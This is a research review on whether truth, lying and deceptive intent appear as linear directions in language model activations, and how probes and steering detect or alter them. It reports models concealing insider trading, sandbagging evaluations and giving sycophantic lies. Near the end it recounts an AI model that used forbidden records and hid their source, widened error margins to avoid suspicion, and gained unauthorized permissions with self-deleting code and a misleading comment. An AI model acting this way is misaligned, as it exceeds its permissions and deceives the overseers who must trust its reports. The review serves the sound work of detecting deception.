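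Several quite different directions can also affect the same trait. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from stories and from pictures, using models that process both. For each emotion, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding either vector while a model processed an image of a face shifted the model's judgement toward that emotion by a similar amount.

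This could mean that the model has two routes to the same judgement, but a single route could also produce this result. Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of a common part of length 0.5 and a part specific to stories or pictures. If the specific parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part, the cosine between the vectors is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only the common part affects the judgement, both vectors steer it equally well. Steering with the common and specific parts separately would help distinguish these explanations.

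Steering studies often use random directions as a control, but this is an easy test to pass. For a small step, the change in behaviour is proportional to the cosine between the chosen direction and the most effective one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.25 would have about 16 times the effect of a random one, even though it is 76 degrees away from the most effective direction.

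Better evidence would show that the direction's natural reading rises and falls with the trait, that steering works at natural strength, and that removing the direction weakens the trait without damaging much else. The emotion vectors meet some of these conditions. Their readings predicted the model's preferences, and higher natural readings on the desperation vector went with more blackmail, though only across six versions of the prompt. Xing and colleagues found that removing the subspace spanned by their six emotion vectors impaired emotion recognition much more than removing a random subspace of the same size. That supports the subspace as a whole, but it doesn't show that each emotion depends on just one direction.

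### Standing dispositions and particular lies

In principle, a single direction can represent a disposition more easily than a lie. A model can store "this character tends to flatter" as one number that stays roughly the same for a whole conversation, and simply use it for each new sentence. To detect lies, the model must compare belief with assertion again for every sentence.

It is less clear that models store dispositions in this way. *Persona Vectors* suggests that a persona may persist over many tokens, which would explain why a vector found in past responses predicts later ones. For emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a persistent state and did not find one. They trained a classifier to recognise which of 15 emotions a character had, including when the character hid it or talked about something else. It was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% for unexpressed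 emotions on neutral topics, while guessing would give about 7%. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned accidental patterns in the training dialogues.

The original emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A model could therefore behave consistently by attending to earlier text when needed, without representing the emotion along a direction at every token. The philosophical paper *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise separates functional emotions from a lasting character.

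Even a perfect direction for a dishonest disposition would be poor at detecting individual lies. Suppose one speaker lies in 50 of 100 statements and another makes 100 honest statements. A probe that scores all of the first speaker's statements 1 and all of the second speaker's 0 has an AUROC of (50 × 0.5 + 100)/150, or about 0.83. But on the first speaker's statements alone, its AUROC is 0.5, because it scores lies and honest statements the same.

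## Truth as one direction or many

To catch individual lies, a monitor needs a signal that can change from one sentence to the next. The obvious candidate is a direction for whether the model represents a statement as true. Truth is also a severe test of how wide a range of subjects one direction can cover, because true statements about triangles, French cities and Frodo's journey to Mordor have little in common besides being true.

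### Why "not" broke the first truth probes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an earlier truth detector for Meta's LLaMA 30B, a small nonlinear network trained on the model's activations for true and false statements about several topics. The detector was right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, a topic left out of its training, but only 37–41% of the time on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised its accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%. The detector had apparently learned something that accompanies truth in ordinary sentences, rather than truth itself.

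In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes on much simpler statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They recorded activations from LLaMA-2 models, mostly at the final full stop. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares this result with the 49% accuracy of a classifier given only the wording.

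Probes still generalized poorly to opposite statements. In the same comparison, probes trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the models also represent how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false.

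Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described this geometry with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one (its polarity). The activation is then approximately

$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where μ is the average for the topic, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction that reverses with polarity. Suppose the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell them apart, so it adds the two readings:

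| Statement | Reading on $t_G$ | Reading on $t_P$ | Affirmative probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The affirmative probe can't tell true negations from false ones, although $t_G$ alone classifies all four statements correctly. So when a probe fails to transfer between two domains, that doesn't prove they lack a common direction. If $t_P$ were twice as long, the probe would score the true negated statement −3 and the false one +3, which would explain accuracy below 50%.

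Bürger and colleagues found that $t_G$, learned from affirmative and negated statements, also separated true from false sentences with "and" or "or". Adding those sentences to the data revealed no important third direction. But true and false statements about cities remained separable after the researchers removed both directions, so the model also had features that tracked truth on that one topic.

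The column for $t_P$ looks like Marks and Tegmark's association feature, since it is positive whenever a sentence pairs Paris with France. If so, determining truth requires comparing association with polarity, just as identifying a lie requires comparing belief with assertion. A truth direction should therefore appear only after a nonlinear step has compared association with polarity.

The changes across the network's layers fit this. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, $t_G$ was dominant. If the directions are perpendicular, the alignment formula from the coloured shapes example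 gives a cosine between affirmative and negated truth of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. The two-dimensional picture seems to describe an intermediate stage in the model's computation of truth.

Training can also favour the general truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Whether the text so far is true therefore helps to predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false statements linearly.

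### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Negation is a small change compared with moving from chemistry to ethics. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
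- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

The first four sets had about 1,200 statements each, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote and the researchers filtered by hand. The ethical set had 4,000 examples from an existing collection.

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked a model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics to learn its own answers. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert who preferred a particular option. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its own answer for the expert's. In the matching honest case, the expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. The main model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, switched to the expert's answer on only 8.5% of questions.

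The other set, expectation-inverted lying, used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. That label is debatable, but it separates whether a statement is literally true from whether it meets the user's expectations.

Linear probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four, but their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on the two lying sets. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, so it tended to rank their examples backwards. The pattern was similar in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

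Then they trained one probe on all the data, including three earlier sets of strategic deception. On new examples from each set, it did about as well as the best probe trained for that set. So one direction could separate honest from dishonest statements in every domain, though most of the separate probes had missed it.

However, that direction can't represent literal truth, because it has to rank false statements as more dishonest in ordinary conversations and true statements as more dishonest in the inverted ones. This is another XOR, so no weighted sum of literal truth and the user's expectation can produce both rankings. Either the model had already compared the statement with the user's expectation, or the probe combined separate directions for separate situations.

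### Perpendicular probes that agree

Ying and colleagues found pairs of truth probes that transferred almost perfectly even though their ordinary cosines were near zero. For example, a probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. This weakens the case, made by several researchers, that low cosines between truth probes are evidence that a model has many unrelated notions of truth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), for instance, reports nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks and offers this as the reason probes fail to transfer.

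This can happen because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions effectively mattered. Two probes can have very different weights in the other dimensions without classifying anything differently. The researchers therefore weighted each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

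$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

In this formula for the Mahalanobis cosine, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, and the two probes would mostly agree on real inputs.

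Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with known distributions, the weighted cosine always explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

Algebraically, the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs. If one probe was trained for those inputs and works well, a probe that gives similar scores will work well too, which makes the 98% less surprising. The measure also can't be used to predict a failure in a new domain, because computing it requires labelled examples from that domain to train the second probe. The 98% is still a good reason to distrust arguments based only on perpendicular weights.

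### Erasing truth one piece at a time

A probe finds one direction that separates true statements from false ones, but there may be others. Ying and colleagues looked for them by erasing each direction they found. For a probe with unit direction *v*, they replaced each activation *a* with *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*, which sets its component along *v* to zero. Then they trained a new probe on the result and repeated the process.

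They first trained probes on all domains together. The first direction's lowest accuracy was 85%, on logical statements. Four more perpendicular directions also worked across the domains. They then removed these directions, along with others shared by smaller groups of domains, and trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

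Five perpendicular directions needn't mean five separate representations of truth. Suppose truth moves activations along (3, 4), but irrelevant variation is so strong on the second axis that a probe relies almost entirely on the first. Erasing the first number leaves a difference of 4 in the second, so the next probe can find a second direction even though the model has only one truth direction.

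Another experiment avoids this problem by using LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to detect a given property while changing the activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues used it to erase one type of truth, then trained new probes. Probes for the erased type performed at chance, while probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data. If all five types used only one shared direction, erasing one type would have erased them all.

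Which domains the new probes transferred to also depended on which type was missing. To explain this pattern, the researchers fitted a model in which each group of domains may have its own shared directions. The fitted model gave the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical truth. The model assumes that a shared direction can only help transfer, so it cannot represent a direction like $t_P$ that means opposite things in different contexts.

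Some directions work for nearly every kind of truth, some for several and some for only one, which is the spectrum the paper's title refers to.

### How post-training moves sycophantic lies

Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lies are closer to other falsehoods in base models than in chat models, which are further trained as assistants (post-training). In the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

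They suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, gives a reason to doubt this. Extra training against sycophancy cut it by 93% in one model and 46% in another, but probes trained on sycophancy still transferred to false statements about as well as before. A model's behaviour can evidently change a great deal without a matching change in this geometry.

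Pandey also found much better transfer than Ying and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three chat models and 0.61 in a fourth. But Pandey's sycophancy probes read the activation at the end of the user's message to detect whether the user was wrong, while Ying and colleagues' probes read the model's own answer to detect whether it had abandoned its belief. A model could represent the user's error along a familiar truth direction and its own capitulation somewhere else.

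### Does the model use the general direction?

Two descriptions fit the four activations in the table of statements about Paris equally well. In the first, the model has two specific truth directions at right angles, (1, 1) for affirmative statements and (1, −1) for negated ones. Their sum is (2, 0), which points along $t_G$, so the "general" direction may be only a sum that a probe computes. In the second, the model has a general direction and another that reverses for negated statements.

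Bürger and colleagues found that true numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate from false ones along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. This result on a new kind of statement favours the general direction, since a sum of two specific directions gives no reason to expect it.

Steering gave a less favourable result. Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. They measured how steering changed the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's. Specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average (about a 5% increase in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease). The specific directions mostly made wrong answers less likely, while the general one made both answers more likely,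 especially the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a superposition of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring but not for steering. This is plausible, but the effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions because all the questions were factual, while the general direction also contained variation related to sycophancy. Steering along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than steering along the general one.

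How the researchers found the directions may also matter. They used the weights of fitted probes, but the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the one along which the model writes it. Marks and Tegmark compared these two kinds of direction in LLaMA-2-13B. They took directions from statements about cities and their negations, then used them to change whether the model called Spanish translations true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated a false statement like a true one, or the reverse.

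| Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a fitted probe (logistic regression) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Average for true statements minus average for false ones | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| The same difference, for probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The middle row is good evidence that the model uses a direction common to geography and vocabulary, at least when it is prompted to label statements as true or false. The last row weakens this evidence, because a direction for text probability did nearly as well in one of the two tests. Truth and probability are strongly correlated for the Spanish statements. Answering a question may also depend less on a truth direction than judging a statement does, since a model can retrieve an inventor's name without first labelling any sentence as true.

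So the model probably uses a fairly general truth direction for some tasks. Nobody has shown that it uses the one direction that covers all of Ying and colleagues' domains, and that direction looks more like a sum of domain-specific ones. For a monitor, the difference matters mainly when it is applied to a new domain. A direction the model uses everywhere should still work there, but a sum covers only the domains that went into it.

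### New domains and longer calculations

Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on, so its success doesn't show how well it would do on an unfamiliar one. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a harder test, in which probes for correct answers were trained on all tasks but one and did much worse on the held-out task. Even the best weighted sum of six other tasks' probes did not recover the held-out task's direction. This is stronger evidence of separate directions than a low cosine similarity, though a common direction could still lie outside the space those six probes span. However, Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer between tasks.

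Some truths are also hard to read with a probe because the model has to compute them. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can evaluate by checking each city. With five cities in the list, the model has to count, and the same probes had an AUROC of only 0.57. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model represented some of the information along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

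"(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is no more abstract than "37 + 15 = 52", but it takes more steps to check. The longer statements also contain more words, which could explain part of the drop, and the largest model had only 9 billion parameters. Still, the drop looks like the limit one would expect from a fixed number of layers.

The evidence on truth gives little support to the idea that abstractness limits what a single direction can represent. One direction can separate true from false across domains as different as definitions, physics, logic, fiction and ethics. Finding that direction from a narrow sample is harder. For example, a probe can fail badly on sycophantic lies if its training data leaves out that kind of dishonesty. Ying and colleagues suggest that intent may form a similar spectrum. If so, a probe trained on one kind of bad intent could fail on another even though a direction that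 covers both exists.

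## Deceptiveness and intent

Deception in the ordinary sense consists of a belief, a message, and an aim to give someone a false belief. A network could have directions for some of these parts but not others.

### The parts of deception

Researchers often leave intent out of the definition of deception because it is hard to observe. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs, whatever the reason. By this definition, a model is deceptive if it invents a citation because training rewarded text that looks like a citation. The paper calls deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chooses its output on that basis.

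They also distinguish between fabrication (saying something false), omission (leaving out something relevant) and pragmatic distortion (saying something true in a way that misleads). All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test fabrication, but only nine test omission and three touch on distortion.

Suppose a car for sale has faulty brakes.

| What the seller does | Believes own words? | Buyer misled? | Aims to mislead? | Deceptive? |
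|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the fault and says the brakes are fine | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Knows about the fault and keeps quiet | no words | yes | yes | yes |
| Knows about the fault and says, truthfully, that the car passed last year's inspection | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Doesn't know about the fault and says the brakes are fine | yes | yes | no | no |
| Plays a crooked seller on stage and says the brakes are fine | no | no | no | no |

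A probe for whether speakers believe their own words would detect the lie in the first row, but it would miss the silence and the misleading truth, and it would wrongly flag the actor as deceptive.

A better detector would compare what the seller believes about the brakes with what the buyer will come to believe. This comparison is another XOR, so the network has to compute the mismatch first. The seller's aim is then easy to add. If *m* is 1 when the beliefs differ and *g* is 1 when the seller wants them to differ, the detector flags deception when *m* + *g* > 1.5.

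The aim to mislead is the most doubtful candidate for a direction. A network could have a direction for the plan "the buyer must not find out about the brakes". But the claim that the seller kept quiet in order to mislead is about what caused the silence, and reading activations is not enough to establish a cause. Testing the claim would require changing the buyer's knowledge or the seller's incentives and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

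It also matters whose intent a probe detects. The near-perfect probe for harmful requests detected the user's. When a model writes dialogue for a dishonest salesman, the intent to deceive belongs to the character. The model itself might also intend to mislead the person it is talking to. A monitor can partly separate the user's intent from the other two by reading only the assistant's turns, but this doesn't separate the character's intent from the model's, since both speak in those turns.

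### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Much recent work builds on a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed to detect the intention to lie, not just the lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers give a model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They ignore the last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. The probe has to distinguish the two instructions using activations on identical words.

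This probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. However, it also flagged some completely honest answers, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. Its training data can explain this. In that data, the model only processed words that the researchers supplied, under an instruction to play a deceptive person, so it never chose to deceive anyone.

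Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The default probe's score ranged from 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie to 0.374 on questions that pressed the model to contradict facts it knew. On one of those questions, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies classified this answer correctly.

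The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens to find out what determines a probe's success. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. They conclude that these probes detect intent rather than content.

The results show that the topic of the facts hardly matters. But the honest and deceptive training examples differ only in their instructions, so a probe that detected the assigned role would produce the same pattern. The percentages also depend on how much the options varied, and the instructions probably varied more than the lists of simple facts.

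One reading of the rest of the study is that deception comes in separate kinds, each with its own direction. A probe trained on dishonesty under pressure raised the lowest score from 0.374 to 0.697, and one trained on concealment did best on deliberate underperformance. Picking the best of many probes after seeing their scores inflates the average, so the researchers split each dataset in half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

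The other reading is that most kinds of deception share a signal of deceptive intent. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. When the researchers generated a test set for each of 16 types of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of them. Chance would give about three, but 8 is far fewer than we would expect if each type had its own direction. The 16 deception probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeiting.

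These readings are compatible, and neither rules out a single direction that covers every type of deception. For nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest, so the information needed to detect deception was present in those datasets' activations. Ying and colleagues' joint probe had already covered several kinds of deception at once in a larger model. Natarajan and colleagues did not find such a direction using any single pair of instructions they tried.

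### Better directions in the same data

A narrow dataset can contain the right direction even when ordinary training misses it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios. The probe's AUROC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

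They then split the role-play activations into 100 principal components and searched for the ones that transferred best. With 14 or 15 components on average, the AUROCs rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data, but the search used labelled examples of the new kind of deception, so these scores are an upper limit on what someone without such examples could achieve.

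Each test set needed a different selection of components, and only five were useful for more than one test set. Although a weighted sum of 15 components is still a single direction, this looks more like a small subspace that several kinds of deception share than one direction for all of them.

Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each component from the examples with the highest and lowest readings, and rate how well the component would transfer. Using only the 19 top-rated components achieved 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading and 25% on underperformance, without any examples from those tests. The components that transferred tended to have more abstract descriptions, while the original probe relied more on surface features of the role-play.

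Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, restricted the probe in a different way. They had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. The first principal component of the characters' average activations separated the two groups, and the default assistant was near the honest group. Probes that used only the first three components transferred better between most pairs of datasets, though some did worse on the kind of data they were trained on.

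The researchers chose the characters to be opposites, so the clean separation is not surprising. The improved transfer is better evidence that playing a dishonest character and giving a deceptive answer have something in common, so the direction may not distinguish the character's intent from the model's. When the researchers added flatterers and blunt critics as characters, the resulting components helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy, which suggests they may capture something broader than deception.

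### Transfer across models and languages

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports much broader transfer. Activations from different models have different numbers of dimensions, so Nyoma represented each activation as a list of 48 numbers, its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on these lists from one of three small models detected lies in the other two with a mean AUROC of 0.933. When Nyoma also changed how the prompt asked for a lie, from a fiction game to a bluffing game, the mean was 0.821. In one model, a probe trained on English lies scored 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

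The prompts that asked for lies were about 73 tokens long and the honest prompts about 43, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler words until the lengths matched. The results across languages stayed the same, but transfer to and from Phi-3, one of the three models, collapsed. The AUROC for a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0.

Padding makes the prompts the same length, but in both games only the deceptive prompts contain a request for something false. A probe could detect that request in any language without detecting deception. A stricter test would give the model the same request every time and compare cases where it lies with cases where it tells the truth.

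*Rift* also has a control for being wrong. Nyoma trained GPT-2 models to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and trained other copies to give only wrong answers. He measured how widely the activations spread over many dimensions, rather than a single direction. The spread was 2.1 to 2.3 times as large in the models that knew the right answer but gave a wrong one as in the copies that were always wrong. But only the first group's prompts contained the trigger word. Without it, those models had almost the same spread as the always-wrong copies (0.076 and 0.077 in the smaller size), so the trigger itself could explain the difference.

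Steering with the average difference between lies and honest answers also failed. Adding it on eight questions never produced a plausible lie, and subtracting it never restored a truthful answer.

### Lying without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares lies a model tells on request with lies it tells without being asked. For the spontaneous cases, the prompts gave Llama-3.1-70B an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another model judged whether each answer was honest. The incentive was present for both honest and deceptive answers, so a probe could not distinguish them just by detecting a request to lie.

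While the model was answering, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception (AUROC 0.999) than from instructed to spontaneous (0.918). Luikham suggests that the signs of spontaneous deception are subtler, so a probe that can detect them also detects the more obvious kind.

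Identifying the type of deception was much harder. A classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty labelled nearly all honest answers correctly, but it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

Steering worked across the two settings. Luikham took directions from the last token of the prompt and added or subtracted them while the model answered. On prompts with only an incentive, adding the instructed-fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting it made 97% of the previously fabricated answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions, though few answers were fabricated without steering.

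At that same token, however, a probe barely predicted spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.60), possibly because the activations did not yet determine whether the model would lie. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two runs with the same prompt have identical activations until they produce different words. If only one run then produces a lie, no probe on the prompt's activations could have predicted which.

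### Which factors change concealment

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a coin-flipping program to explain why deceptive output is weak evidence of an aim to deceive. One coin determines whether the program outputs a plan to trade on inside information, and another determines whether it outputs a plan to admit this. A quarter of the time, the output is a plan to make the trade and hide it, even though nothing in the program favours hiding.

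The paper describes four mistakes that researchers can make:

- treating a later report as proof of an earlier decision
- treating a randomly sampled answer as the one the model preferred
- assuming that a model prefers a false answer because the answer misleads someone
- treating a deceptive strategy as the model's own invention when it came from the prompt or the training data

The mistake about earlier decisions matters most for probes, because a probe can read a secret that is in the model's context but not a decision the model hasn't made. Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so when asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the text had assigned a secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%.

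Shkolnikov then had Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B play Alpha, a trading system that had acted on a secret tip. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favored denying that it had received the tip, before sampling any words.

| Change to the prompt | Gemma (percentage points) | Qwen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The manager does not already know about the tip | +33 | +13 |
| Alpha's goal is to maximise returns, and concealment keeps the gains | +12 | +9 |
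| Alpha's goal is to maximise returns, and concealment loses the gains | +3 | +4 |
| The prompt supplies the tactic of hiding the source, and not just a motive | +48 | +24 |

The effect of the manager's knowledge is the most relevant to deception, since denying the tip can only mislead someone who doesn't know about it. This effect suggests that the models represent what the other person knows and use it when they answer. But it depends heavily on the wording of the question. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. The results in the two middle rows come from positively framed questions.

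If the models had been pursuing Alpha's stated goal, that goal should have reduced concealment when concealment lost money. Instead, the goal still increased concealment slightly. This comparison is tentative, because the models did not reliably register the payoffs. Shkolnikov also told the models that Alpha was fictional and that their own performance was scored separately. Their own score affected their preferences more than Alpha's gains did. For Gemma, the effects were 6 points and 1 point, and for Qwen, 11 points and 3 points.

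None of this showed that the model had an objective of its own. The prompt supplied Alpha's role and goal, the model's score and, in the strongest case, the tactic. Any concealment that remained without these could have come from patterns in the training data.

That standard may be impossible to meet, since everything a model does comes from its training, its input or random sampling. People's goals also have outside causes, and we still call those goals their own. For safety, it would be more useful to know whether a model keeps pursuing the same aim when its role, incentives and instructions change. A direction could help test this if the model's activation along it predicted concealment across all those changes.

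Causal tests can also show that a direction controls something narrower than its name suggests. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and examined a truth probe's direction with an SAE. Only about 12% of the latents most aligned with the probe were also among the latents the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared latents changed 13–27% of answers, compared with 6% for latents that only the probe relied on. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way, so the intervention made the model say "false" more often without making it more honest.

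### Concealment features in recent models

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for the mechanism behind concealment in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. Among 112 latents that could change the response, the two with the most influence on the others represented secrecy and obscuring information. Suppressing this pair made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously hidden it, compared with 46% for other pairs. Amplifying the pair made the model hide the word in only 17% of the cases where it had previously revealed it.

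Keeping a secret on request is deception only if it gives someone a false belief. The experiment shows that a few latents can control whether a model withholds information, but it gives little evidence about why the model does so.

Evidence from less artificial settings comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes two cases in which early versions of the model covered up their actions. In one, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but its overly broad search returned the answer to its task. The model submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Latents for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active at the time. No concerning latents had been active when the model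 wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident.

In the other case, the model used a configuration file to get permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. It gave a harmless reason for this in a code comment. A latent for concealed or deceptive actions was active while the model wrote the line that set off the exploit. Anthropic did not see such cover-ups in the final version.

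These latents were active during real attempts at concealment, including when the visible text gave an innocent explanation. But they don't reliably indicate a dishonest aim. When Anthropic used such latents to monitor training, it had to filter out transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction.

In a third case, a safety filter blocked a risky setting, and the model planned to let the user add the setting later. Latents for secrecy and evasion were active, although the text mentioned neither. Another tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model saw the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents tracked getting around a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

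In a session where the model was searching for login credentials, strongly amplifying one of these latents, which represents unsafe code, made it stop and refuse. Suppressing the same latent also reduced the searching, because the model went back to ordinary methods. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic attributes this to such latents representing both the act and its wrongness. Steering further along a "deception" direction therefore does not always produce more deception.

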